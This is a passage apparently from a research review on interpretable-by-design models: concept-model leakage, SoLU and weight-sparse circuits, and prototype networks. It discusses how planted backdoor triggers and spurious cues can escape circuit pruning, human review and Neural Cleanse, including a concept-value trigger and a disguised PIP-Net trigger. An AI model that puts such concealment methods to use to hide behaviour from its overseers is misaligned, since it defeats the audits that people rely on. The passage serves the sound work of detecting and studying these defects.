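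Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for anything in a unit's value that the concept label cannot predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the target for the raw value is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from that target. In the knee example, the raw values behind 0.95 and 0.60 are about 2.94 and 0.41. Their squared distances from 3 are 0.004 and 6.7, so training would push the second value towards the first and the marker would lose its influence. The model also adds random noise to each value, which hides small differences.

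To test this, they withheld some properties of the images from the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the concept layer removed, beyond what the true concepts already removed. The table gives the results, in per cent, for an ordinary concept model and the strictest version of the minimal one.

| Images | Unnamed information, ordinary | Unnamed information, minimal | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, minimal |
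|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes (MPI3D) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Artificial scenes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the artificial scenes, the label is an object's shape, and the concepts are other properties of the scene, which provide little information about shape. The ordinary model predicted all the concepts correctly and still got the shape right 99.9% of the time, so its concept values must also have carried information about shape. The explanation hides this defect completely because it lists only the other properties as reasons for the shape. It is misleading, but the model did not rely on a spurious cue, because it used the object's actual shape.

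The results for photographs are much less dramatic. On the birds, the concept layer kept 3.8% of the unnamed information, the same as an ordinary network without concepts, and the remedy reduced this only to 2.4%. The remedy hardly helped on the small photographs, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied data. Ordinary concept models do have a practical fault on photographs: their error can rise when people correct several concepts. But researchers did not plant or find, in any of these experiments, a spurious cue that reached the head through the exact size of a correct concept value. The hospital marker is a hypothetical example, as is Parisini and colleagues' cancer model that hides signs of metastases in its value for tumour grade. For spurious cues and backdoors, the experiments show only that the channel exists and can carry enough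 information to decide the label.

### Unnamed values beside the concepts

A hybrid model has a side channel that gives the head unnamed values as well as the concepts. This is also leakage, but the explanation lists it separately. With a linear head, a reader can see how large it is. If the named concepts of a knee X-ray contribute 1.0 point towards "severe" and the unnamed values contribute 3.5, the concepts account for less than a quarter of the total. The reader still cannot tell whether the 3.5 comes from the bone or from the hospital marker.

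Adding a separate unit for unlabelled information may not keep that information out of the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent concepts, where the model had to predict "yes" if at least two were true. They labelled only two concepts and added one free unit for the third. The free unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and in some runs it picked up information about the labelled ones. The labelled units still contained information about the missing concept, much as they did without the free unit.

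### The case for leaving leakage in

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes that leakage is a fault in itself. Espinosa Zarlenga, who introduced concept embedding models with colleagues in 2022, points out that real concept lists are almost always incomplete. Nobody can classify reptiles reliably from a list that omits scales, and annotating every useful concept for every image is expensive. A model that uses only the labeled concepts will then be too inaccurate for anyone to want to use.

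The paper's main example is a bird classifier with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A strict model, whose head was trained on the true concepts, reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. Concept quality was almost the same (93.7 against 93.9, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect).

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign only under two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part holds all the information about the label that the image contains and the concepts lack. The second, localisation, is that each concept's own information sits in the component that changes when a person corrects that concept. To encourage both, training includes an extra penalty for wrong labels when all concepts have their true values. The model with 500 unnamed values did not benefit from corrections without this penalty, but did with a strong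 one. Only the first condition is proven to follow from the penalty. The argument for the second is that networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the corrected values where they already are is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

The head's weights also seem to support this. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the leaky and the strict model. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 for two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the average was 2.01. But the leaky model has 500 other weights per species, and many small contributions can together outweigh five large ones. The concepts do not explain its 26 points of extra accuracy.

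Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that incomplete concepts cannot fully explain a strict model's predictions either. The second claim confuses the model's prediction with the correct label. The concepts in a strict model with 22 concepts cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species, but a reader can use them to account for every prediction the model makes, including its mistakes.

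Successful corrections are good evidence that the named concepts do what they should. The evidence is weaker for embedding models, where corrections can help because they pass on the label. Successful corrections give no evidence about what the unnamed values contain. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

They are hard to dismiss because the sufficiency condition makes the problem worse. It requires the unnamed part to keep everything in the image that helps predict the label, which in the knee data includes the hospital marker. A model that met both conditions perfectly would respond sensibly when the radiologist corrected its value for bone spurs, but the marker would still add points to the total.

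## What can stay hidden in a sparse model?

When a head receives 500 unnamed values, a hospital marker can easily add to the score unnoticed. Sparse models make this harder by limiting the active units, nonzero weights or input parts behind each decision. The reader has much less to check, but still has to know that nothing outside the displayed part affects the answer.

### Few active units

A unit, or neuron, is a single number in a layer's output. In ordinary language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more features (properties of the text, such as being written in German) than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons.

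Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this in language models at the AI company Anthropic. They changed the activation function, a fixed formula that a layer applies to its raw values u. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, is

SoLU(u) = u × softmax(u).

The softmax turns a list into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest values get by far the largest shares. Multiplying each value by its share lets strong neurons suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A feature on one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps 95% of its size, while a feature spread over four, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter. This pushes training toward giving a feature its own neuron.

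To see whether this worked, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at the text that activated it most, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion weights, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it.

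SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a layer normalisation after it, a step that subtracts the average of a list and divides by its standard deviation. The result depends on the pattern of the values and not on their overall size:

| List before normalisation | Average | Standard deviation | List after normalisation |
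|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.66 | (1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90) |
| (0.04, 0.02, 0, 0) | 0.015 | 0.0166 | (1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90) |

Elhage and colleagues interpreted the values before the normalisation. Someone doing this would call the neurons in the first list active and those in the second practically silent, but after normalisation the rest of the network receives the same four numbers from both lists.

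Normalisation can also undo the suppression completely. A feature spread over four neurons as (1, 1, −1, −1) leaves SoLU as (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), and layer normalisation turns it back into (1, 1, −1, −1). Elhage and colleagues now believe this is part of why performance recovered. They suspect that a SoLU layer holds two tiers of features, one on single neurons and one spread over many weak values, and that the weak tier matters mainly when no neuron is strongly active. In (4, 0.04, 0.02, 0), for example, the strong first neuron reduces the influence of the two small values by about 99%.

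One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. He did not sort the examples blind, so the result may be biased. Elhage and colleagues warn that the SoLU values alone could "create a false sense that one understands all the features".

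They later also became more pessimistic about the 60%, because the examples that activate a neuron most show only what it does when it is strongly active. Reviewing PIP-Net's prototypes by their ten closest patches has the same weakness. Nobody planted a defect in these SoLU models, but a trigger detector made of weak, spread-out values would look like noise before the normalisation and could still change the answer.

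The normalisation may not preserve all the information. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one small language model to the later layers of another. The joined model did worse when the early layers came from a SoLU model and the later ones from an ordinary model than the other way round, which suggests that SoLU models hold less useful information internally. But the models had only three and four layers. In a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe the layer-normalisation effect as SoLU's main limitation and as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of one step.

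### Few weights

Weight-sparse training is such a constraint. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each part of the language model and set the others to zero. A zero weight guarantees that two components have no direct connection, but a small weight does not.

Besides the choice of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues examined 19 other small tasks in Python code, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a pruning procedure looked for the smallest group of nodes, or circuit, that could still do it with every other node frozen at its average value over the training data. The standard target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right continuation. At any given loss, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense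 model that predicts code equally well overall. When the researchers instead froze only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

They then worked through three circuits by hand, for about a day each, and one exposed a flaw. This circuit decides whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold, but the average shrinks as the text grows. With made-up numbers, two open brackets among 20 pieces of text give 0.1, and the same two among 100 give 0.02. If the threshold is 0.07, the model correctly treats the short list as nested but treats the long one as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, which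 it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

A flaw outside the circuit is much harder to see than this one, which was part of it. Suppose someone had trained the model to choose the wrong quotation mark whenever a certain variable name appears earlier in the file. The node that detects the name would be inactive in all the task's examples, so freezing it would change nothing, and the pruning procedure would remove it. The diagram's twelve nodes and nine connections would all still be correct, but they would not show the flaw.

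A careful reader could look beyond the diagram, because the trigger has to reach the answer through some nonzero weight. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, which leaves only 32 to examine. But the backdoor could bypass these components and act on the output elsewhere. The bracket circuit is also harder to check, because its six channels have 283 connections, and 59 components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. None of the 20 tasks involves a planted trigger or a spurious cue, so the results do not show whether a reader would find one.

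Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the leading systems. As a possible way around this, they have trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between the two. The readable circuit is then in the sparse model, and the dense model's own decisions do not pass through it.

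### Circuits that the model does not use

Pruning can also produce a circuit that misrepresents the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits, clearly on two of three tasks. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which "is" should follow a sentence with a male name and "when" a sentence with a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right, although ordinary stories are unlikely to teach this rule. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning had apparently created the behaviour by choosing which nodes to switch off.

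A more realistic test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should match the gender of the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a model can get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have been following the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

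These circuits are misleading explanations even though they are small, readable and accurate on the data used to find them. A model with a bad rule could equally yield a circuit with a good one. Individual nodes also changed what they responded to, including one that responded to male names in the full model and female names in the pruned one.

Layer normalisation also contributes to the problem. Pruning removes most of the values that feed the last normalisation, so it scales up the few that remain, and a small push towards the right word becomes a large one. When Drori kept the scaling from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Keeping the scaling made circuits generalise better in one model and worse in another, so it is not a complete fix.

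Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. Drori's experiments also differed from the original ones by setting discarded nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that freezing would have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that freezing at the average is itself a weak test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with values that the node takes on other inputs, and their circuits do not fully pass it. One reply to Drori's post proposes letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off, to make the circuit fail as badly as possible. That would be better suited to finding hidden defects, although it would still use only the inputs that somebody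 had thought to include.

### One description per weight

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one nonzero weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 short tests that might describe them, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

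A good test should capture the weight's whole effect and nothing else. To check this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim restore the weight only where the test is true, and then only where it is false. For the "import" weight in the Python model, the first restoration recovered 100% of the lost performance and the second 0%. They count a weight as interpretable if the first recovers at least 75%, the second recovers at most 25%, and the test is true at no more than half of the positions in the text. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that met these criteria.

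| Model | On the text used to write the tests | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight-sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The strictest column shows the clearest contrast between sparse and dense models. The paper's summary reports 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the three columns. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strict test. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

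Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but this is true only because they count zero weights as explained. If 99% of the weights are zero, explaining 15% of the others raises the total from 99% to 99.15%. Anything the model does, including a backdoor, happens in the 1% of weights that are not zero.

The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, so the "import" weight would have the same description whether it made the correct module name more likely or a wrong one. Almost all the tests concern the current word or its close neighbours, and none depends on something like being inside an open string.

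The method would probably miss a backdoor, because the new text comes from the same source as the text used to write the tests. A weight that matters only when a rare trigger appears hardly affects predictions on ordinary text. Removing it would change the loss by less than the measurement noise, and any description of it would fit by accident. An unexplained weight would not suggest a backdoor, since 85% of the nonzero weights in the Python model fail the strict test.

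### Few input parts

The remaining way to make a model sparse is to have it predict from only a small part of the input. A selector network takes the whole input, picks a few pixels or words, and sends only these to a predictor network, which gives the answer. The selected parts are the explanation, and they pass the causal test because the answer depends on them.

In 2021, researchers mostly used such pairs of networks to explain data or other models. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that these explanations can fail to show the evidence for a prediction. They trained an existing method, L2X, to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel per picture, and it was right 96% of the time. No single pixel is enough to identify a digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit and passed the answer on through the pixel's position. If it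 always picks one particular pixel for a 3 and another for a 7, the predictor only needs to learn which position goes with which digit.

This can happen whenever the two networks train together, because the objective rewards correct answers from few parts, however those parts led to the answer. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input parts as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of parts selects at most one part. Rewarding shorter explanations therefore favours the code over the evidence. Codes are also easy to find, because a model that picks 4 patches from a 14 by 14 grid has about 60 million possible selections, far more than it needs to encode a label and a degree of confidence.

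A code of this kind could hide a spurious cue completely. For example, a knee model might be allowed to display only two patches of each X-ray. Its selector could detect the hospital marker, then pick two patches on the left of the joint if the marker is present and two on the right if it is absent. The radiologist would see bone and cartilage in every explanation, even though the marker decided every case.

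Jethani and colleagues prove that a selector can also optimize the objective while omitting features that only determine which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of dying. The selector can use the troponin value to choose the one imaging result it shows, and the predictor can infer from that choice which rule to apply. Troponin would then never appear in the explanation, although it affects every patient's prediction. If a hospital marker took the place of troponin, the reader would see sensible medical evidence but not why the model weighed it as it did.

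Jethani and colleagues' check, EVAL-X, uses a separate network to judge the selections. This evaluator learns to predict the label from inputs in which each part is hidden or shown at random with equal probability. Because these random selections are unrelated to the label, the evaluator cannot learn the selector's code. If the selector's choices give accurate predictions with its own predictor but poor ones with the evaluator, the selector was encoding the answer in its choice of parts. An older check trains a new predictor on the selector's own choices, so that predictor would learn the code too and the check would miss the problem. They also built REAL-X, a method that trains the selector against such an evaluator from the start.

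EVAL-X has a practical weakness with very short explanations. A digit picture has 784 pixels, so the evaluator almost always trains on pictures with roughly 350 to 430 pixels visible and almost never on one with a single pixel. Its output for a one-pixel selection therefore extrapolates to a kind of input it has not seen. EVAL-X can also miss cases where the selected parts contain real evidence and their arrangement adds a little more. When it correctly detects a problem, it shows that the displayed parts cannot account for the answer, but it does not show what the selector used instead, because the selector is a network that sees the whole input and has no readable part.

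## When do people reading the model find the defect?

People have found real defects by reading interpretable-by-design models. One of the best examples is PIP-Net, the network in which Baniecki and Biecek hid their triggers.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained PIP-Net on four collections of medical images. One was a public collection of skin lesion photographs with a well-known flaw. About half of the photographs of benign lesions contain a coloured oval patch, used to calibrate the colours, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. A network can therefore learn that a patch means "benign".

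PIP-Net learned this, and 43 of its prototypes responded to the patches. To show that the patches affected decisions, Nauta and colleagues pasted them into photographs of malignant lesions. They then switched off the patch prototypes by setting their weights in the head to zero, without retraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Before | After switching off the patch prototypes |
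|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |

The 94.1% did not reveal the problem. The network classified every benign lesion with a patch correctly, but it missed more than 90% of malignant lesions when a patch was pasted next to them. Switching off 43 prototypes fixed nearly all of these errors and lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points. A gap of 3.6 points remains between malignant lesions with and without a pasted patch, so other prototypes may still respond weakly to patches, or the patches may cover something useful.

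The defect was also visible in the individual explanations, and a doctor would very likely have noticed it. For benign lesions with a patch, an explanation contained 13.6 prototypes on average before the repair and 2.6 after it, so about four fifths of the prototypes had come from the patch.

But no doctor took this test. Nauta and colleagues knew about the patches from earlier work and used existing outlines of them to identify the 43 prototypes, counting any prototype that overlapped a patch in at least 20% of the places where it appeared. They say a person could have done the same by eye, because only 119 prototypes affected the predictions. That is plausible, but the experiment shows that a reader can remove a known cue, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

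### Emergency views and plaster casts

The hip X-ray study provides better evidence that people found a defect by reading the model. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net to detect hip fractures in images from a Dutch hospital, and it was 94.0% accurate. When they looked through the prototypes, they noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards "fracture" appeared only in one type of view. The hospital takes this view in the emergency room, for patients who cannot move. Most people who cannot move their hip have probably broken it, so the network could use the view to predict a fracture without using any information about the bone.

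After Nauta and colleagues switched off these 20 prototypes, about half of the images with that view scored zero for both classes, so the network gave no answer for them. The view had been its only evidence for those images. They leave it to future work to find other evidence the network could use to recognise these fractures.

Looking through the prototypes also revealed errors in the data. In the ankle X-rays, one prototype for "fracture" showed plaster casts and splints. These images came from follow-up appointments and should not have been in the collection. In a public collection of bone X-rays, a prototype for metal hardware matched an image wrongly labelled normal. Another prototype there, which counted towards "normal", showed rotated text. PIP-Net's pre-training helps with such checks because it forms prototypes for anything that recurs in the images, including what the head later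 ignores.

A trauma surgeon from the hospital helped compare the prototypes with medical knowledge, but some remained unclear. The prototype with the most weight for hip fractures always appeared where the thigh bone meets the socket, although the fracture is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the network may have picked up signs of arthritis or bone loss, which become more common with age. The next most important prototype covered the fracture in some images and missed it in others, and the researchers leave open whether it is a shortcut. In these cases the surgeon could see from the rectangle where the network had found its evidence, but not what the evidence was.

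All four tasks had only two classes. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that PIP-Net did much worse on chest X-rays with 14 labels. It gave meaningful predictions for only "no finding" and "support devices", and scored zero on every measure for the other 12 labels. Training had presumably collapsed, so there was no working model whose prototypes a doctor could have reviewed.

### Laypeople who correct the network

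Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, tested people directly using ProtoPDebug, a method that works in rounds. For each prototype in a ProtoPNet, people see the training photographs on which it scores highest, with the matching area highlighted. If they judge the area to be a bad reason for the classification, the software runs it through the encoder and adds the resulting numbers to a list of forbidden patches. Particularly good patches go on a separate list. The network then trains further, with one penalty for prototypes that resemble a forbidden patch and another for prototypes that drift away from the good ones. The rounds end when nobody objects to any prototype.

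The test with people used five bird species for which the network relied heavily on the background. In each round, a new group of ten laypeople judged whether a highlighted area covered part of the bird or only the background. They took six seconds per image on average and agreed with each other 96% of the time. Before correction, the network had prototypes for branches in two species and for the sky in a third. After the correction, it mostly avoided these but began to use the sea for another species. After two rounds, people accepted all the prototypes.

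The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Two species gained 0.26 each, and the other three gained between 0.01 and 0.06. These gains are probably close to the largest the method can achieve on birds, because Bontempelli and colleagues chose the species by measuring how much the background mattered. They had shown that the cue existed before anyone looked at a prototype.

They also applied the method to chest X-rays, where earlier researchers had found that networks recognised COVID-19 partly by annotations and other traces of how hospitals took the images. Members of their own lab judged the prototypes this time. After several rounds, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor for a choice between two classes.

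The method assumes that a bad cue affects the answer only if some prototype responds to it. This is true of ProtoPNet's head, which receives only prototype scores, but the same prototype may also respond to something legitimate. In the JPEG experiment, the highlighted areas covered birds' heads, so laypeople choosing between "bird" and "background" would have accepted all of them.

### Removing a prototype without retraining

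Donnelly and colleagues wanted to make such corrections faster. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet on these photographs. They then told 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, each person removed 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes.

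The standard deviation was 44.6, which is large for 31 people inspecting the same network with the same instructions. Some must have left in many prototypes that others removed. The squares were bright, artificial and described in advance, so the task was about as easy as such a task can be.

Once people had chosen, the computation took 2.1 minutes on average, against 93.7 for ProtoPDebug. Donnelly and colleagues keep the encoder and the prototypes fixed and look for all heads that predict almost as well as the best one. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately

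L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The acceptable heads form an ellipsoid around w*. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, so the software checks whether any point of the ellipsoid has a zero in that place.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two prototypes have similar pictures and a weight of 1 each, and that the Hessian H of the loss has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting one weight to zero and leaving the other at 1 raises the loss by 0.5. If the other weight can also change, it rises to 1.9 and the loss grows by only 0.095. Donnelly and colleagues saw this in a real network, where removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. Accuracy therefore falls less when the remaining weights can adjust than when people only delete weights. After the removals in the bird experiment,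 accuracy fell by 0.5 points with their method and by 6.4 points with plain deletion.

The same mechanism could bring part of the cue back. The second prototype might show a bird's wing, which the readers would not object to, while its score also rises a little when a coloured square is present. Nearly doubling that prototype's weight would then nearly double the square's effect through it.

In a second experiment, on skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found defects but could not fix all of them without losing accuracy. They identified ten of the network's 21 prototypes that either missed the lesion or repeated another prototype. Removing nine of these raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software indicated that removing the tenth would seriously reduce performance, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

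Donnelly and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the software warned them against an unreasonable change. But a doctor should worry most about a prototype that appears to rely on a spurious cue and adds about 12 points of accuracy. If the test images contain the same cue as the training images, removing the prototype will lower test accuracy. Here, reading the model exposed the apparent defect, but the reader then had to choose between a classifier she could not trust and one that was wrong 42% of the time.

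### A short list of features

Sparse heads give a reader fewer features to check, which is how a reader could notice the glass bottle feature in the quill classifier of Wong and colleagues. They report that the approach helped identify spurious correlations, explain mistakes and diagnose biases in image and language models, and that experiments with people supported its readability.

The natural correction for the quill is the same as for PIP-Net, setting the weight of the bottle feature to zero. This requires knowing that the feature represents a bottle, which took post hoc tools to find out. The sparse head is also a different model from the original network. A reader can use its short list of features to check the sparse model, but the list may omit features that the original dense head used, because fitting the sparse head can drop them.

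### Sixty lists of concepts

The readers in these studies looked at pictures, but Lai and colleagues gave theirs lists of concept values from bird photographs. They mixed 30 lists that contained their planted trigger with 30 clean ones and asked three computer vision experts to find the backdoored lists. They also gave the task to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, and ran it three times.

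They report F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged lists that really contain the trigger) and recall R (the share of triggered lists that the reader flagged):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Someone who flags all 60 lists without reading them has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so they score 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5 = 0.667. We can also use precision and recall to work out how many lists each reader flagged.

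| Reader | Triggered lists flagged (of 30) | Clean lists flagged (of 30) | Correct answers (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 | 29 | 31 | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 8 | 9 | 29 | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 2 | 29 | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, run 1 | 26 | 30 | 26 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, run 2 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, run 3 | 29 | 30 | 29 | 0.652 |
| Flag everything | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.667 |

Expert 1 has the best score because the only list they passed as clean happened to be clean. If it had been triggered, the score would have been 0.652. GPT-4V flagged every clean list in all three runs, and the seven lists it passed were all triggered. The experts knew exactly half of the lists contained a trigger, yet they flagged 59, 17 and 3 lists.

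The interviews suggest why. One expert complained that much of the data was "actually mislabeled" and compared the task to looking for a needle in a haystack. If clean lists also contain wrong values, a wrong value is not a sign of a backdoor. Another expert looked for unusual combinations of concepts but noticed only small, inconsistent disturbances.

The test is too small to show that the trigger is undetectable. With 60 lists, random guessing gets between 23 and 37 right about 95% of the time. A reader who could spot the difference well enough to be right 60% of the time would still score in that range in about two out of three such tests. The instructions also told the experts not to rely on the photographs or the class labels. GPT-4V received both and did no better, but it is several generations behind current models. The test therefore shows only that nobody clearly beat a trivial answer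 under conditions that favoured the attacker.

### Trusting the explanation of a wrong answer

People were also poor judges of explanations in an earlier and much larger study, *HIVE* (Kim et al., 2022), which had nearly 1,000 participants. *HIVE* tested four methods. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are prototype networks, and BagNet is another interpretable-by-design model, which shows a heatmap. Grad-CAM is a post hoc tool that draws heatmaps for dense models.

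The explanations made people trust the predictions, including the wrong ones. According to the Princeton Visual AI Lab's summary, participants tended to believe an explanation whether or not it was correct, and they struggled to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones for all four methods. They also judged similarity differently from the prototype networks, which is the problem the JPEG experiment exploited.

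Although the explanations had not helped them recognise mistakes, participants still preferred a model with explanations. They were willing to give up the most accuracy for explanations in high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, where they wanted a model without explanations to be 10.9% more accurate on average before they would choose it.

HIVE seems to contradict the bird experiment of Bontempelli and colleagues, where laypeople agreed almost perfectly and their corrections improved the network, because the two studies asked people for different things. In the bird experiment, people judged whether a patch showed a bird or a branch, which anyone can do. In HIVE, they had to decide whether a prediction was right, given that one wing resembled another. That requires knowing which similarities matter for the species. Most people don't know this, so the explanation seems convincing to them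 because both pictures do show wings.

### What made a cue easy to find

The table compares the cues that reading exposed with some that it did not.

| Cue | Visible in the pictures or values on display | Had prototypes or features to itself | Readers could recognise it as a bad reason | Exposed by reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patches beside skin lesions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Emergency view of the hip | yes | yes | yes, with medical knowledge | yes |
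| Branches, sky and sea behind birds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| JPEG compression | barely | no | no | no |
| Disguised trigger in PIP-Net | no, if the pictures are clean | no | no | mostly not |
| Trigger made of 20 concept values | yes | no | no | no |

A visible cue is not enough for people to find a defect, as the concept trigger shows. The coloured patches were visible and also had their own prototypes, which people could recognise and switch off. If a single prototype had responded to both ragged edges and patches, switching it off would have removed a valid reason along with the bad one.

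The architecture influences whether a cue gets its own prototype. PIP-Net's pre-training seems to encourage separate prototypes, but nothing guarantees them, and an attacker can work against them, as Baniecki and Biecek did with their disguised backdoor.

Some defects take more knowledge to recognize than others. A reader can reject a branch without knowing much about birds. But a layperson would see the 20 hip prototypes as normal pictures of hips, and could object to them only by knowing how the hospital treats immobile patients. In most of the successful cases, the reader's knowledge also came from outside the model. Earlier studies had described the skin patches and the COVID-19 cues, Donnelly and colleagues had planted the squares and told people what to look for, and Bontempelli and colleagues had picked the birds whose backgrounds mattered. The hip view and the casts are the main examples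 of defects that people apparently found without looking for them.

We cannot tell from these discoveries how often readers miss a cue, because in real data we know only about the cues that somebody noticed. Measuring the miss rate requires a network with cues that the experimenters know about and the readers do not. Donnelly and colleagues had a suitable network and 31 readers, and could have measured the rate just by leaving out the sentence about coloured squares.

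## Does analysis find what reading the model misses?

Post hoc analysis has exposed flaws that reading the model could not. For example, saliency maps and tests that blacked out body parts in images suggested that concept encoders were not using the features their concepts named. But an analyst needs some idea of where to look, and most of the evidence on analysis depends on how much the analyst knew beforehand.

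### Searching a concept model for a trigger

Lai and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on one of their backdoored bird models. For every class, this tool searches for the smallest patch that makes a model assign any image to that class. If the model has a planted trigger, the trigger's target class should need an unusually small patch. The tool measures how far each class's patch size lies from the median, in units of the typical spread, and flags a class whose patch is more than two units below the median.

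The search flagged species 44 and 16, with scores of 2.6 and 2.2. The real target, species 0, scored only 1.0, and in the wrong direction, because its patch was slightly larger than the median (about 25,230 against 25,050). The 15 patch sizes that Lai and colleagues list differ by less than 4%. If each pixel counts as one unit, every patch covered more than a third of the picture, so none resembled a small trigger. The two flags are probably noise, since chance alone should produce four or five among 200 species.

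The search could hardly have succeeded, since the poisoned photographs were unaltered and the trigger is a combination of 20 concept values. Lai and colleagues conclude that standard defences fail against such attacks, but their evidence is one tool, tested on one model, that searched pixels instead of concept values. The same search over the 116 concept values would be much more relevant, and much easier than a search over 65,536 pixels. For each species, it would look for the smallest set of values that makes the model classify any bird as that species. A readable concept layer helps even if no person can spot the trigger, because it gives the software a short list of numbers to search.

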